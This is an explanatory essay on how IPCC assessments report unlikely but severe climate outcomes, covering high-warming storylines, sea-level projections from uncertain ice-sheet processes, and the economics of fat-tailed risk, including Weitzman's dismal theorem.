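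The method largely follows Sutton's *A simple proposal to improve the contribution of IPCC WGI* (2018), which appeared a few months after AR6's authors first met. Sutton had been a lead author of AR5, and he thought that Working Group I told policymakers too little about the tails. It concentrated on likely ranges and usually described more extreme values only with a term such as "very unlikely", which he believed policymakers would take as advice to ignore them. He also objected that it used the same terms for both ends of a range, although the hot end is far more harmful. According to the University of Reading, where he worked, Sutton compares worst-case climate information to home insurance. People insure against fire because the loss would be so large, even though they don't expect a fire.

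He illustrated the point with two curves. One showed a probability distribution for climate sensitivity consistent with AR5, and the other showed costs rising exponentially with sensitivity. When he multiplied them, the risk was greatest at high sensitivities, well above the most probable value. He acknowledged that the exact result depends on the shapes of the curves at the high end, where they are least certain.

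Sutton wanted the IPCC to choose a modest number of important quantities and describe a "physically plausible high-impact scenario" for each. Each scenario had to be consistent with all the available evidence and much more harmful than anything in the likely range. Authors would state the scenario's likelihood and its consequences separately, with a confidence level for each. For example, AR5 called a sensitivity above 6°C very unlikely (medium confidence). Sutton would have added that such a sensitivity would very likely cause warming well above 2°C by 2100 in every AR5 scenario except the lowest (high confidence). AR5 already contained all of this information, but in different places.

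He expected some colleagues to call this scaremongering and suspected that fear of that charge had kept earlier reports so close to the likely range. Sutton (2019) argues in *Climate Science Needs to Take Risk Assessment Much More Seriously* that reports also stayed there because many physical scientists see their job as making projections and leave risk assessment to others.

Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018), in *Storylines*, define a storyline as a physically self-consistent sequence of past or plausible future events. They assign it no probability and instead examine what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible. They distrust probabilities based on counting climate models because the models share structural errors and the observational record is too short to test long-range projections directly.

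One example is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. Snow piled up for two days, and then a warm front brought a narrow stream of very moist air. Rain and meltwater caused floods and mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel. Forecasters had not predicted the event because their models did not capture a small circulation of air inside one valley. To build a future storyline, researchers could keep the same sequence of weather and ask what happens when warmer air brings more moisture, or when the rain falls in winter and runs off frozen ground.

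The two proposals differ on whether to assign a probability. Sutton asked for a rough likelihood, preferably "very unlikely" (0–10%), and thought that trying to be more precise under deep uncertainty was unlikely to work. Shepherd and colleagues wanted no likelihood assigned. AR6 did not fully settle this difference.

### How AR6 built its storylines

The IPCC's usual projections are poorly suited to studying unlikely, very high warming. They draw on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling groups run the same experiments. Nobody designed this set of models to cover everything the climate might do, so warming could exceed even the hottest model's projection.

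The IPCC's *Future Global Climate*, the AR6 chapter on projections, therefore adopted Sutton's approach. It started with an emissions scenario, mainly SSP1-2.6 (low emissions) or SSP5-8.5 (very high emissions), and took the upper bound of the very likely range of warming for 2081–2100. That range combines model simulations with observed warming and the assessed climate sensitivity, so the hottest models alone did not determine it.

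| Global warming in 2081–2100 | SSP1-2.6 | SSP5-8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, relative to 1995–2014 | 0.9°C | 3.5°C |
| Upper bound, relative to 1995–2014 | 1.5°C | 4.8°C |
| Best estimate, relative to 1850–1900 | about 1.8°C | about 4.4°C |
| Upper bound, relative to 1850–1900 | about 2.4°C | about 5.7°C |

The lower two rows add 0.85°C, the warming between the two baseline periods. They show that warming could go well above 2°C even with low emissions. The baseline also affects how far the upper bound seems to be from the best estimate. For SSP1-2.6, the upper bound is two-thirds higher than the best estimate when warming is measured from 1995–2014, but only about one-third higher when it is measured from 1850–1900.

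Two methods then translated these global figures into regional estimates. The simpler one scaled up the average pattern of warming across all the models until global warming reached the upper bound. The other averaged the five models whose global warming came closest to that bound. A further average, of models that warm even more, showed what might lie beyond it, using five models for SSP5-8.5 and four for SSP1-2.6.

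Under SSP5-8.5, warming at the upper bound would make Amazonia and most land outside the tropics more than 6°C warmer than in 1995–2014, and large parts of the Arctic more than 10°C warmer. In the models that warm by more than the upper bound, parts of Amazonia warm by more than 8°C and most other tropical land by more than 6°C.

Even under SSP1-2.6, a scenario in which governments cut emissions deeply, much of Eurasia and North America would warm by 2°C to 3°C at the upper bound, and the Arctic by more than 4°C. Models that exceed that bound project more than 3°C of warming over land in the northern middle and high latitudes and more than 6°C in the Arctic.

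The maps for the upper bound depend partly on the method. Under SSP1-2.6, the five-model average has less warming in the North Atlantic than the best-estimate map, and a larger area of cooling. The two methods produce more similar maps under SSP5-8.5, but the maps still differ in whether the extra warming is strongest inside or outside the tropics.

Rainfall is harder to map because the hottest models do not always have the largest rainfall changes. At the upper bound under SSP5-8.5, annual rainfall changes by about 30–40% more than in the best-estimate pattern. It increases by more than 30% in many regions north of 50°N and, depending on the season, falls by more than 30% around the Mediterranean. But in parts of Australia, India, West Africa and the west coast of North America, rainfall increases in some models and decreases in others, so the model average hides much of the change.

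The chapter also includes maps of the wettest and driest plausible result at each location, with a warning not to read either map as a possible future. No single model produces the whole map, and values for neighbouring locations may come from different models. The five-model averages have a milder version of this problem. Each model is physically consistent, but their average may not be, so it only loosely fits Shepherd and colleagues' definition of a storyline. The maps also cover only one twenty-year period and do not show how the climate would reach that state.

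### What reached the Summary for Policymakers

Allan and colleagues, in statement C.3 of the summary, list warming "substantially larger" than the very likely range among several low-likelihood outcomes that "cannot be ruled out and are part of risk assessment". The others include ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation and some combinations of extreme events.

According to Statement C.3.1, if global warming exceeds the very likely range for a given scenario, many regional changes, including in rainfall, would exceed their very likely ranges too (high confidence). Allan and colleagues specify that this includes low-emissions scenarios. They add that the impacts could be very large, for example through more frequent and intense heatwaves and heavy rain, and that the risks are especially high if emissions are high.

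C.3.1 keeps the conditional form that Sutton asked for. It expresses high confidence in what would follow from the extra warming, without suggesting that the warming itself is probable. It also keeps the point that such warming could occur even with low emissions, which matters to a government that assumes climate disaster happens only if nobody cuts emissions.

Neither statement includes the storylines' numbers or maps. The upper bound for SSP1-2.6 appears elsewhere in the summary, for example as the edge of the shading on a graph of global temperature, but C.3.1 does not give its value of about 2.4°C. C.3.1 also does not mention that the Arctic might warm by more than 10°C under SSP5-8.5, or that the hottest models have known faults. It could have included one more sentence stating that, even with low emissions, there is up to about a 5% chance of warming above 2.4°C by the end of the century.

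The IPCC's longer Technical Summary does have maps and regional figures. It also contains a finding that would have been very useful to ministers. In a high-warming storyline, warming reaches 2.5°C or more even if the world stays within a carbon budget that would likely limit it to 2°C. A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming reaches a given level, and its size depends on how strongly the climate responds.

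### What a planner can do with a storyline

Planners can use a storyline as a stress test, starting from the point at which something they manage would fail. Suppose a power station can cope with up to 5°C of local warming. If the best estimate for the area is 4°C, the station looks safe, but a storyline with 6°C shows that it needs a backup. The owner can learn this without knowing the probability of 6°C, although that probability would affect how much to spend on the backup.

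New York's experience with Hurricane Sandy in 2012 suggests what such information can achieve. From 1995, studies simulated floods from specific hypothetical storms and identified the transport facilities most at risk. As Shepherd and colleagues recount, the city still opened a new subway station, costing about $550 million, at South Ferry in 2009 without substantial flood defences. Sandy flooded it, and it did not reopen until 2017. But because the transit authority knew which tunnels would probably flood, it removed electrical signal equipment from them before the storm. Most of the subway was running again within a week, instead of the month it might otherwise have taken.

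The studies therefore helped with cheap emergency measures but did little to bring about expensive construction. Shepherd and colleagues argue that people respond more readily to a concrete event than to a statistic, and the subway case partly supports this. It also shows that a vivid and accurate scenario may not be enough when the precaution costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

AR6's storylines give planners less detail than the New York studies did. Their maps show changes in annual average temperature and rainfall, but a power station is more likely to fail during a heatwave than in average conditions. The IPCC says that changes in seasonal rainfall and in extremes may be larger, and that the maps do not capture the largest possible regional changes, which would require separate storylines about atmospheric circulation and local feedbacks. A planner would have to combine the maps with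 local models before using them for design.

### Whether the hottest models are believable

Climate scientists often call models "hot" if they warm more than the other evidence supports. The IPCC acknowledges that all the models above the very likely range tend to overestimate historical warming. A model that overestimates past warming may well overestimate future warming too, and a critic could use this to dismiss high-warming storylines altogether.

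The IPCC kept these models partly because some of them represent several aspects of the present climate well. It also described what would have to be true for the real climate to be so sensitive. Air pollution would need to have hidden a lot of past warming by reflecting sunlight, or the pattern of ocean surface temperatures would need to have held warming back temporarily, or both. Clouds would also have to amplify warming strongly, and reconstructions of past climates would have to be substantially wrong. The IPCC considers each condition unlikely or very unlikely but has not ruled any out.

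The objection is much weaker for the storyline at the upper bound. That storyline takes its global figure of 4.8°C under SSP5-8.5 from the assessed range, which already accounts for past warming. The five models determine only how the warming is distributed, and scaling the average pattern of all the models partly checks that distribution. For the storyline above the bound, the doubtful models also determine the amount of global warming. The 6°C figure for land outside the tropics therefore deserves more weight in planning than the 8°C figure for parts of Amazonia.

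Under SSP5-8.5, the five models near the bound include two versions of CESM2 and two of CNRM-CM6-1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separately built models would be. Sutton had asked authors to emphasise physical constraints and not to rely on model results alone. AR6 discusses the physical conditions for very high warming, but its maps come entirely from models.

Removing every hot model would make the projections look more reliable, but it would leave researchers with few simulations of the climate that worries them most. Using these models to explore consequences, while taking the probability from other evidence, seems a reasonable compromise as long as readers know about it, but readers who see only C.3.1 do not.

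### The missing probability

In the chapter, the IPCC calls warming above the upper bound "by definition extremely unlikely". In the Technical Summary, it says the hot models are useful for exploring risks "even in the absence of a quantitative assessment of likelihood". These statements are compatible if the first is about global warming and the second is about regional warming. The chance that global warming exceeds the bound in a given scenario is below 5%, but nobody has estimated the chance of a particular map of regional warming. Amazonia could warm by 8°C with somewhat less global warming if local conditions amplified the warming there, or by less than 8°C with more global warming.

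Even the 5% applies only if the world follows the scenario in question. Researchers usually don't assign probabilities to emissions scenarios, because emissions depend on human decisions. The overall chance of exceeding some temperature is a sum over the possible scenarios:

overall chance = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ

Here s₁ is the probability that the world follows the first scenario, q₁ is the chance of exceeding the temperature in that scenario, and so on. AR6 gives information about the q's, which describe how the climate responds, but not about the s's. So it can't provide the overall probability of exceeding 5.7°C, and a reader who takes "extremely unlikely" as that probability is implicitly assuming that the world will follow SSP5-8.5.

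### Lower emissions in the next set of scenarios

Modelling groups are now running a new set of scenarios for AR7, as part of the seventh phase of the model comparison project (CMIP7). Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compared the highest scenario in each generation by running them all through the same 841 versions of a simple climate model. These versions match AR6's assessment of climate sensitivity and the warming observed so far.

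| Highest scenario | IPCC report | Median warming in 2100, relative to 1850–1900 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | AR4 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | AR5 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | AR6 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | AR7 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

The new High scenario assumes that governments roll back their present climate policies, yet its carbon dioxide emissions from 2024 to 2100 are only about half those of SSP5-8.5. The scenario's designers consider the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible because solar power, wind power and batteries have become cheap and coal use has levelled off. Hausfather estimates that this progress explains about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the path implied by current policies. The rest of the gap exists because SSP5-8.5 was always a worst case rather than a likely outcome.

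The top of the 5–95% range for the High scenario, 4.4°C, is slightly below the median for SSP5-8.5. Warming that once required very high emissions and an average climate response would now require high emissions and an unusually strong response. AR6's SSP5-8.5 maps are a poor choice for a planner's ordinary worst case because they combine emissions that now look implausible with a climate response that was already extremely unlikely. The SSP1-2.6 storyline remains much more plausible. Its closest equivalent in CMIP7, the Low scenario, has a median of 1.8°C in 2100 and a 5–95% range that extends to 2.7°C.

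A strong climate response can produce severe warming even on a moderate emissions path, especially after 2100. Under the Medium scenario, in which countries keep the policies they had in 2025, the chance of exceeding 4°C is about 3% by 2100 but about 25% by 2150. Under the High scenario, it is about 60% by 2150. If a planner gives the High scenario a 10% probability and the Medium scenario 90%, the overall chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 25%, or 28.5%. The Medium scenario accounts for 22.5 of those percentage points. Dismissing the High scenario as too pessimistic would lower the planner's estimate only to 25%.

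CMIP7 may also reveal a part of the tail that earlier comparisons largely missed. Modellers used to run every model with the same carbon dioxide concentrations. In CMIP7, the models that can simulate the carbon cycle will start from emissions and calculate the concentrations themselves. If forests and oceans absorb less carbon than expected, the projections will show more warming from the same emissions. AR7 could therefore include a storyline about failing carbon sinks as well as one about a very sensitive climate. The assessment team will also have to decide whether to look beyond the High scenario, since the scenario designers gave none of the scenarios a probability and warned that real emissions could fall outside the range.

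## Reporting sea-level rise from poorly understood ice-sheet processes

The IPCC can estimate how likely extreme warming is in a given emissions scenario, but it often can't do the same for extreme sea-level rise, because the largest possible contribution comes from ice sheets that nobody can model reliably. The West Antarctic Ice Sheet alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 m. Most of it rests on ground below sea level, which exposes it to a warming ocean.

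The IPCC's first three assessments treated an ice-sheet collapse this century as improbable. In 2001 the IPCC wrote that scientists now widely agreed it was "very unlikely". *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) describes how surprising observations then undermined that agreement. In early 2002, for example, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up in about a month, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Ice-sheet models reproduced neither event. Since then the IPCC has reported the danger in three different ways.

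### AR4: a range that left out faster ice flow

In AR4's Summary for Policymakers, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. RealClimate (2007), a blog run by climate scientists, broke down the best estimate for the warmest scenario. Expansion of the warming seawater added 28 cm and glaciers added 12 cm. The ice sheets lowered the total by 3 cm, because the IPCC expected Antarctica to gain more ice than Greenland lost. The IPCC assumed that the recent speed-up in ice flow would keep contributing at its 1993–2003 rate, at most 0.7 mm a year, until 2100. This adds no more than about 7 cm in a century and makes no allowance for further acceleration.

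The chapter did include an estimate of up to 17 cm for faster ice flow, but called it illustrative and left it out of the total. Adding it would have raised the top of the range to 76 cm. The chapter also presented its range only as the spread of model results and did not call it "likely". In the summary, a table heading stated that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the text warned that larger values were possible.

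Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that such caveats do little once a summary has printed a number, because policymakers anchor on it. Extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* show that they were most troubled by AR4's range, which was narrower than the 2001 report's and had a lower upper limit, even though scientists had just discovered that they understood ice sheets less well than they had thought. The 2001 summary had also estimated how much West Antarctica might contribute to sea-level rise after 2100, while AR4's summary did not mention West Antarctica. Oppenheimer and colleagues attributed this to a lack of consensus about the models, and pointed out that the IPCC could have used expert elicitation or extrapolated from past observations.

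"The Limits of Consensus" (2007) compared the ice-sheet case to the ozone hole. Before the hole was discovered in 1985, nearly all models of the ozone layer omitted the chemical reactions that caused it, and assessments played down the possibility that the models were missing something. To avoid a repeat, the paper suggested short special reports on subjects such as ice sheets, written by small groups and perhaps by competing teams.

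*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science*, called several of these statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The letter has a point, because the summary did disclose what it had left out. But the complaint about anchoring concerns what readers remember, so disclosure doesn't answer it.

Other observers were also divided. Some called it courageous to withhold a likely range that the science could not support. Others thought a range that included only some ice-sheet processes would confuse people. Kopp and colleagues think AR4 may have led some users to plan on the partial range alone. More expert users did better. The United Kingdom's 2009 assessment compared AR4's range plus the extra ice flow with its own high-end scenario, which it recommended for contingency planning and deciding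 what to monitor.

### AR5: a likely range with a caveat

The IPCC went back to giving a likely range in AR5. For very high emissions, the range was 0.49–0.95 m by 2100, measured from the 1995–2014 average that AR6 later adopted. AR5 added that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level could push the rise substantially above this range. It stated with medium confidence that the extra rise this century would not exceed "several tenths of a meter".

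This was a clear improvement for sea-wall designers, who could now add perhaps half a metre as a test. The estimate has also held up fairly well, since AR6 found its own results for 2100 broadly consistent with it. The caveat was printed with the tables in both the chapter and the summary.

Few readers seem to have used the IPCC's caveat. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that relied on AR5's numbers and had no IPCC author on the team to explain them. Four considered a larger Antarctic contribution, but only one gave the caveat as a reason. The other three teams evidently knew about the danger from other sources.

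The likely range caused more trouble. It ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model results, which would normally make it a 90% range. Because the models might share errors, its authors gave it only about a 66% chance of containing the true value. Four of the five regional assessments still treated it as a 90% range, and none treated it as a 66% range. If the remaining probability is split equally between the two sides, the intended chance of exceeding 0.95 m, the top of the range, was about one in six, but readers who treated it as a 90% range would put it at one in twenty. Five assessments are a small sample, but specialists wrote them, and a city engineer would probably not have done better.

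### How an ice cliff could collapse

By AR6, the IPCC also had to assess new, much higher projections of sea-level rise involving a process called marine ice-cliff instability.

The front of an Antarctic glacier usually floats on the sea as an ice shelf, which holds back the ice resting on the seabed behind it. In a warmer climate, meltwater can run into cracks in the shelf and split it apart. If the shelf disappears quickly, it may leave a tall cliff of grounded ice. The stress in the cliff increases with its height, and above some height the stress exceeds the strength of the ice and the face breaks off. If the ice behind is just as thick or thicker, the new cliff is also too tall to stand, and the collapse continues inland without further warming.

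Marine ice-sheet instability, which doesn't require a cliff to break, can occur where the seabed slopes downward toward the interior of the ice sheet. As the ice retreats, the line where it starts to float moves into deeper water, so more ice flows across the line and causes further retreat. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms in a Simple Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2016) notes that collapsing cliffs may help trigger the instability.

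DeConto and Pollard included cliff collapse in an ice-sheet model in 2016. In their model, cliffs began to fail when they stood 80 m above the water, and those taller than 100 m retreated by up to 10 m a day. They based this rule on a few observations at one glacier in Greenland and another on the Antarctic Peninsula. With very high emissions, the model projected that Antarctica alone would raise sea level by up to 1 m by 2100 and by more than 15 m by 2300. A 2021 update reduced these figures to about 0.35 m and 9 m (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024, *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice*). Nobody has yet directly observed runaway cliff collapse, and most ice-sheet models do not include it.

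### AR6: separate ranges for medium and low confidence

Evidence for ice-cliff instability was limited and specialists disagreed about it, so *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change*, the AR6 chapter by Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues, kept it out of the likely range but still published numbers for it. The chapter based the likely range on two large sets of ice-sheet simulations, to which it assigned medium confidence. It also gave further projections based on the updated ice-cliff model and on a structured expert elicitation that Bamber and colleagues published in 2019.

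The elicitation covered both Greenland and Antarctica, with warming stabilising at either 2°C or 5°C. Fox-Kemper and colleagues used the 2°C answers in the low-emissions scenario (SSP1-2.6) and the 5°C answers in the very-high-emissions scenario (SSP5-8.5). Experts can allow for processes that no model includes, but readers can't tell from the resulting percentiles which processes the experts had in mind.

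The results for SSP5-8.5 are below, in metres above the 1995–2014 level. Each cell has the median, followed by the 17th and 83rd percentiles.

| Basis of the projection | Antarctica's share in 2100 | Total rise by 2100 | Total rise by 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-confidence processes | 0.12 (0.03–0.34) | 0.77 (0.63–1.01) | 1.32 (0.98–1.88) |
| Ice-cliff model | 0.34 (0.19–0.53) | 0.99 (0.82–1.19) | 3.48 (2.57–4.82) |
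| Expert elicitation | 0.21 (0.02–0.56) | 1.00 (0.70–1.60) | 1.79 (1.22–2.94) |

A "probability box" combines the methods by recording the lowest and highest value that any of them gives for each percentile. For 2100, the lowest 17th percentile is 0.63 m and the highest 83rd percentile is 1.60 m, so the low-confidence range is about 0.6–1.6 m. Unlike a weighted average of expert opinions, the box doesn't require anyone to decide how much weight to give the ice-cliff model. Its width shows how much the methods' results differ. But its upper edge always comes from the most pessimistic method, even if the evidence for that method is weak.

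The Summary for Policymakers by Allan and colleagues gives medium-confidence likely ranges for sea-level rise of 0.63–1.01 m by 2100 and 0.98–1.88 m by 2150. It adds that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150, labelled low confidence, "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. A graph shows this possibility as a dashed line above the shaded likely ranges. "Cannot be ruled out" is less vague here than usual because it comes with a size, a date and a reason, although it has no probability.

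The summary doesn't mention that the two figures rest on different evidence. For 2100, the top of the box comes from the elicitation, and much of it is due to Greenland. The experts' 83rd percentile for Greenland is 0.59 m, compared with 0.18 m in the medium-confidence projections. For 2150, the top comes from the ice-cliff model alone. Without that model, the highest 83rd percentile would be 2.94 m, too low to support the figure of 5 m.

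The dashed line is also lower than a worst case, though it is easy to mistake for one. It follows the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence box, so there is still a 17% chance of a higher rise under the most pessimistic method. For 2100, the 95th percentile is 2.3 m.

With low emissions, the poorly understood processes make little difference by 2100. The ice-cliff model's range of 0.35–0.48 m is within the likely range of 0.32–0.62 m, though the elicitation's range reaches 0.79 m. The IPCC has no low-confidence projections for scenarios between low and very high emissions, because researchers had not published enough work on them. Present policies lead to emissions in that gap, and Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what level of emissions would make the instabilities start to matter.

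### Tests at Thwaites Glacier

Morlighem and colleagues tested ice-cliff instability at Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, where earlier work had suggested a rapid collapse. They replaced the old rule for cliff failure with one from detailed simulations of how ice deforms and breaks. Under the new rule, cliffs up to 135 m above the water are stable, and cliffs just above that height retreat by only about 1 m a day. The rate rises steeply with height, so a very tall cliff could retreat faster than DeConto and Pollard had assumed.

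The researchers put this rule into three ice-sheet models, removed all the floating ice at once and ran the models for 100 years. The ice front stayed close to where it started. Few places had cliffs above 135 m, and even there the ice broke off at no more than 6 to 7 m a day. Removing the floating ice also made the glacier flow up to 3 km a year (about 8 m a day) faster, which replaced the ice as it broke off. The faster flow thinned the ice near the front by 100 m a year or more, which lowered the cliff.

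A second experiment tested conditions more favorable to the instability. The researchers forced the glacier to retreat for 50 years into a deeper basin, removed the shelf again and exposed cliffs above the threshold over large areas. The front retreated slightly for a couple of years and then stopped. In further tests, the retreat became unstoppable only when cliffs broke off 25 times faster.

Most of the assumptions favoured collapse, including the sudden loss of the shelf, but the failure rule did not. Its developers consider it conservative because cliffs would probably fail at lower heights and retreat faster in a more realistic simulation. The models also omit the ordinary breaking-off of large flat icebergs. The results concern one region, mostly in this century, so they don't exclude cliff collapse elsewhere or later. Morlighem and colleagues stress that Thwaites could still retreat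 through marine ice-sheet instability.

Their study therefore considerably weakens the figure of 5 m by 2150, which depends on the older cliff rule. It affects the figure for 2100 less, because that figure would stand even if the IPCC dropped the ice-cliff model, although some of the experts may have had cliffs in mind. In their high-end estimate, van de Wal and co-authors focus less on the instabilities and more on the timing of ice-shelf collapse, which is also very uncertain.

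### Whether coastal planners use the low-confidence figures

Kopp and colleagues studied how people read the earlier reports, and they leave open whether AR6's approach works better. They expect it to make policymakers' work easier, but many of them helped write the AR6 chapter. They propose testing the approach by checking whether future regional assessments interpret the likely range correctly and consider outcomes well above it.

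American states had already shown that planners will use a high-end figure if it is easy to find. A 2017 scientific assessment for California had a table with several percentiles and an extreme scenario called H++. The state's 2018 planning guidance reproduced the table and boxed certain columns. It recommended the 83rd percentile for decisions where people could tolerate some risk, and H++ where they could tolerate almost none. Maryland's report, by contrast, moved the ice-cliff projections from its tables to its text because of concern that readers might overlook the difference in confidence.

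AR6 followed California's example more than Maryland's. The chapter's main table has a separate column for the low-confidence projections under SSP5-8.5, and an online tool gives local versions. AR6 also advises people with a low tolerance for risk to consider sea-level rise above the likely range. It shows planners when the sea might reach a given height, such as the top of a sea wall.

In one early sign of uptake, the low-confidence evidence helped to set a national planning figure in the United States. A government task force used 2.5 m by 2100 as its highest scenario in 2017, then lowered this to 2.0 m in 2022 on the basis of AR6. But Kopp and two of his co-authors had worked on several of the American assessments they discuss, so we can infer little from this about planners without such help.

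A number published for a poorly understood process may also soon be out of date. The ice-cliff model's estimate for 2100 fell by about two-thirds in five years, while a building code or a sea wall can last for decades. A planner who sees only "5 m by 2150" can't tell that it depends on one model, or that the experiments at Thwaites are a reason to revisit it. The IPCC could fix this by naming the source of each figure in the summary.

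## Weighing small probabilities against very large damages

Even when unlikely, severe outcomes are well described, a government must still decide how much to spend on avoiding them. Economists usually start from expected damage. Unlikely outcomes can dominate it if, as outcomes get worse, damage rises faster than probability falls. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard University, argued that this may be the case for climate change. If so, ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's expected costs and benefits, cannot give a reliable answer. Economists have disputed his argument since he first made it.

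### Two tails with the same 5%

If the probability outside AR6's very likely range splits equally, there is at most a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 5°C. The range does not show how that probability is spread over higher values. This matters because two curves can both put exactly 5% above 5°C but assign different probabilities to much higher values.

The first is a lognormal distribution with a median of 3°C, which means that the logarithm of the sensitivity follows a bell curve. The second has a power-law tail above 5°C with an exponent of 3:

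probability of exceeding s = 5% × (5/s)³

Doubling the temperature always divides the probability by eight under the power law, whereas under the lognormal each doubling reduces it by a larger factor than the one before.

| Sensitivity above | Lognormal | Power law | Power law ÷ lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 6°C | 1.3% | 2.9% | 2 |
| 8°C | 0.08% | 1.2% | 15 |
| 10°C | 0.005% | 0.6% | 120 |
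| 20°C | 1 in 2 billion | 0.08% | 1.6 million |

Both curves fit the IPCC's statement about 5°C equally well. Observations can hardly settle which is better, because nobody has data from hundreds of doublings of carbon dioxide on a planet like ours.

Economists call the power-law tail "fat" and tails that fall much faster "thin", but they disagree about which distributions count as fat. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, includes even the lognormal, because its probability eventually falls more slowly than an exponential. The lognormal's tail is still far thinner than the power law's, and comparing the two is enough to show why the tail's shape matters.

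### Adding the damage

A damage function gives the loss at each level of warming, usually as a share of economic output. In a mild function, the loss might be 0.25% of output times the square of the warming in °C, while in a steep one it might rise with the fourth power. If both give a loss of 2.25% at 3°C, researchers could not tell them apart by studying moderate warming. At 5°C, the mild function gives a loss of 6% and the steep one 17%. The steep function reaches the maximum loss, 100% of output, at about 7.7°C, and the mild one reaches it at 20°C.

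The table shows the expected damage, as a percentage of output, from a lasting doubling of carbon dioxide. It uses the lognormal curve up to 5°C and either curve above that.

| Tail and damage function | From sensitivities up to 5°C | From sensitivities above 5°C | Share from above 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, mild | 2.3 | 0.4 | 15% |
| Power law, mild | 2.3 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Lognormal, steep | 3.2 | 1.6 | 34% |
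| Power law, steep | 3.2 | 2.8 | 46% |

Outcomes above 5°C have the same total probability in every row, but their share of the expected damage ranges from 15% to 46%. The damage function matters at least as much as the thickness of the tail here, because a thin tail with steep damages is worse than a fat tail with mild ones.

In the last row, the damage rises with the fourth power of the warming, while the probability of each further degree falls with the fourth power, so every degree above 5°C adds the same 0.5% of output to the expected damage. Without the 100% limit on damage, the sum would grow forever. But a catastrophe could destroy more than one year's output. If the limit is ten years' output, the contribution from warming above 5°C rises from 2.8% to 7.0%, and if it is a hundred years' output, to 14.4%. With the lognormal tail and the same steep damages, the contribution is 1.7%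 in both cases.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who developed one of the best-known climate-economy models, names this difference in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He imagines officials deciding how far from a fault line people may build, planning first for the worst earthquake in a century and then for rarer and rarer ones. If the safe distance changes a good deal but eventually settles, the problem has "weak tail dominance". If it keeps growing, from 100 m to 200 m to 400 m and beyond, the problem has "strong tail dominance" and no best distance exists.

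### The dismal theorem, step by step

According to Weitzman's "dismal theorem", strong tail dominance can arise from ordinary statistical reasoning, even without assuming a fat tail at the start. Weitzman considers two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. He sets present consumption to 1 and treats future consumption after all climate damage, C, as uncertain.

The first ingredient is a standard assumption about how welfare depends on consumption, called constant relative risk aversion:

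U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

The number η measures how strongly people dislike large losses, and Weitzman considers a value of 2 plausible. With η = 2, an extra pound is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99% of it.

He then asks how much people today should give up to provide one extra, certain unit of consumption in the future. The answer is

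M = β × average of C^(−η)

where β discounts the future and the average runs over all possible futures. It is easier to work with the logarithm of consumption, Y = ln C. If Y = 0, people are as rich as today, and if Y = −4.6, they have lost 99%. In these terms, C^(−η) equals e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y becomes more negative.

Suppose that Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The average then has a simple, finite value:

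M = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

Economists use this formula all the time. It works because the bell curve's probabilities fall even faster than the exponential grows.

But nobody knows s, which represents how strongly the climate and the economy amplify a disturbance. Weitzman treats existing knowledge as n observations of Y. Before seeing them, the analyst gives each possible s a weight proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k expresses stronger prior knowledge. This gives very large values little weight but does not exclude any. The observations then shift weight towards the values of s that fit them.

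To predict the future, the analyst has to average over all the bell curves that are still possible. A few of them are very wide, and these contribute nearly all the probability far from the centre. The average is a Student's t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but its tail falls only as a power law, 1/|Y|^(n+k).

For very bad futures, the terms in the average that defines M are therefore proportional to

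e^(η|Y|) / |Y|^(n+k)

The exponential in the numerator eventually outgrows any power in the denominator, so the sum diverges and M is infinite. More data increases n and makes the tail thinner, but M remains infinite for any finite number of observations. Weitzman shows that this result does not depend on the bell curve, because uncertainty about s fattens the tail of almost any distribution in the same way.

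However, the divergence may arise only at extremely low levels of consumption. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, the terms shrink as Y falls to about −5, where consumption is 0.7% of today's, and then grow. With n + k = 100, they start growing only at about Y = −50, where the whole world's consumption would be worth less than a penny. An infinity that comes from such futures is not a forecast. Weitzman puts a lower limit on consumption, and his theorem describes what happens as that limit approaches zero.

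### Putting a bound on the loss

The limit comes from an analogy with individual risk. People don't give up everything they own to avoid a tiny chance of death. Economists calculate the "value of a statistical life" from what people pay for safety, and Weitzman puts it very roughly at 100 times a person's annual consumption. He writes λ for the corresponding value of avoiding the worst case for civilisation, which should presumably be higher than 100, but nobody knows by how much. With η = 2, the lowest consumption that counts is 1/(1 + λ) of today's level, or about 1% for λ = 100.

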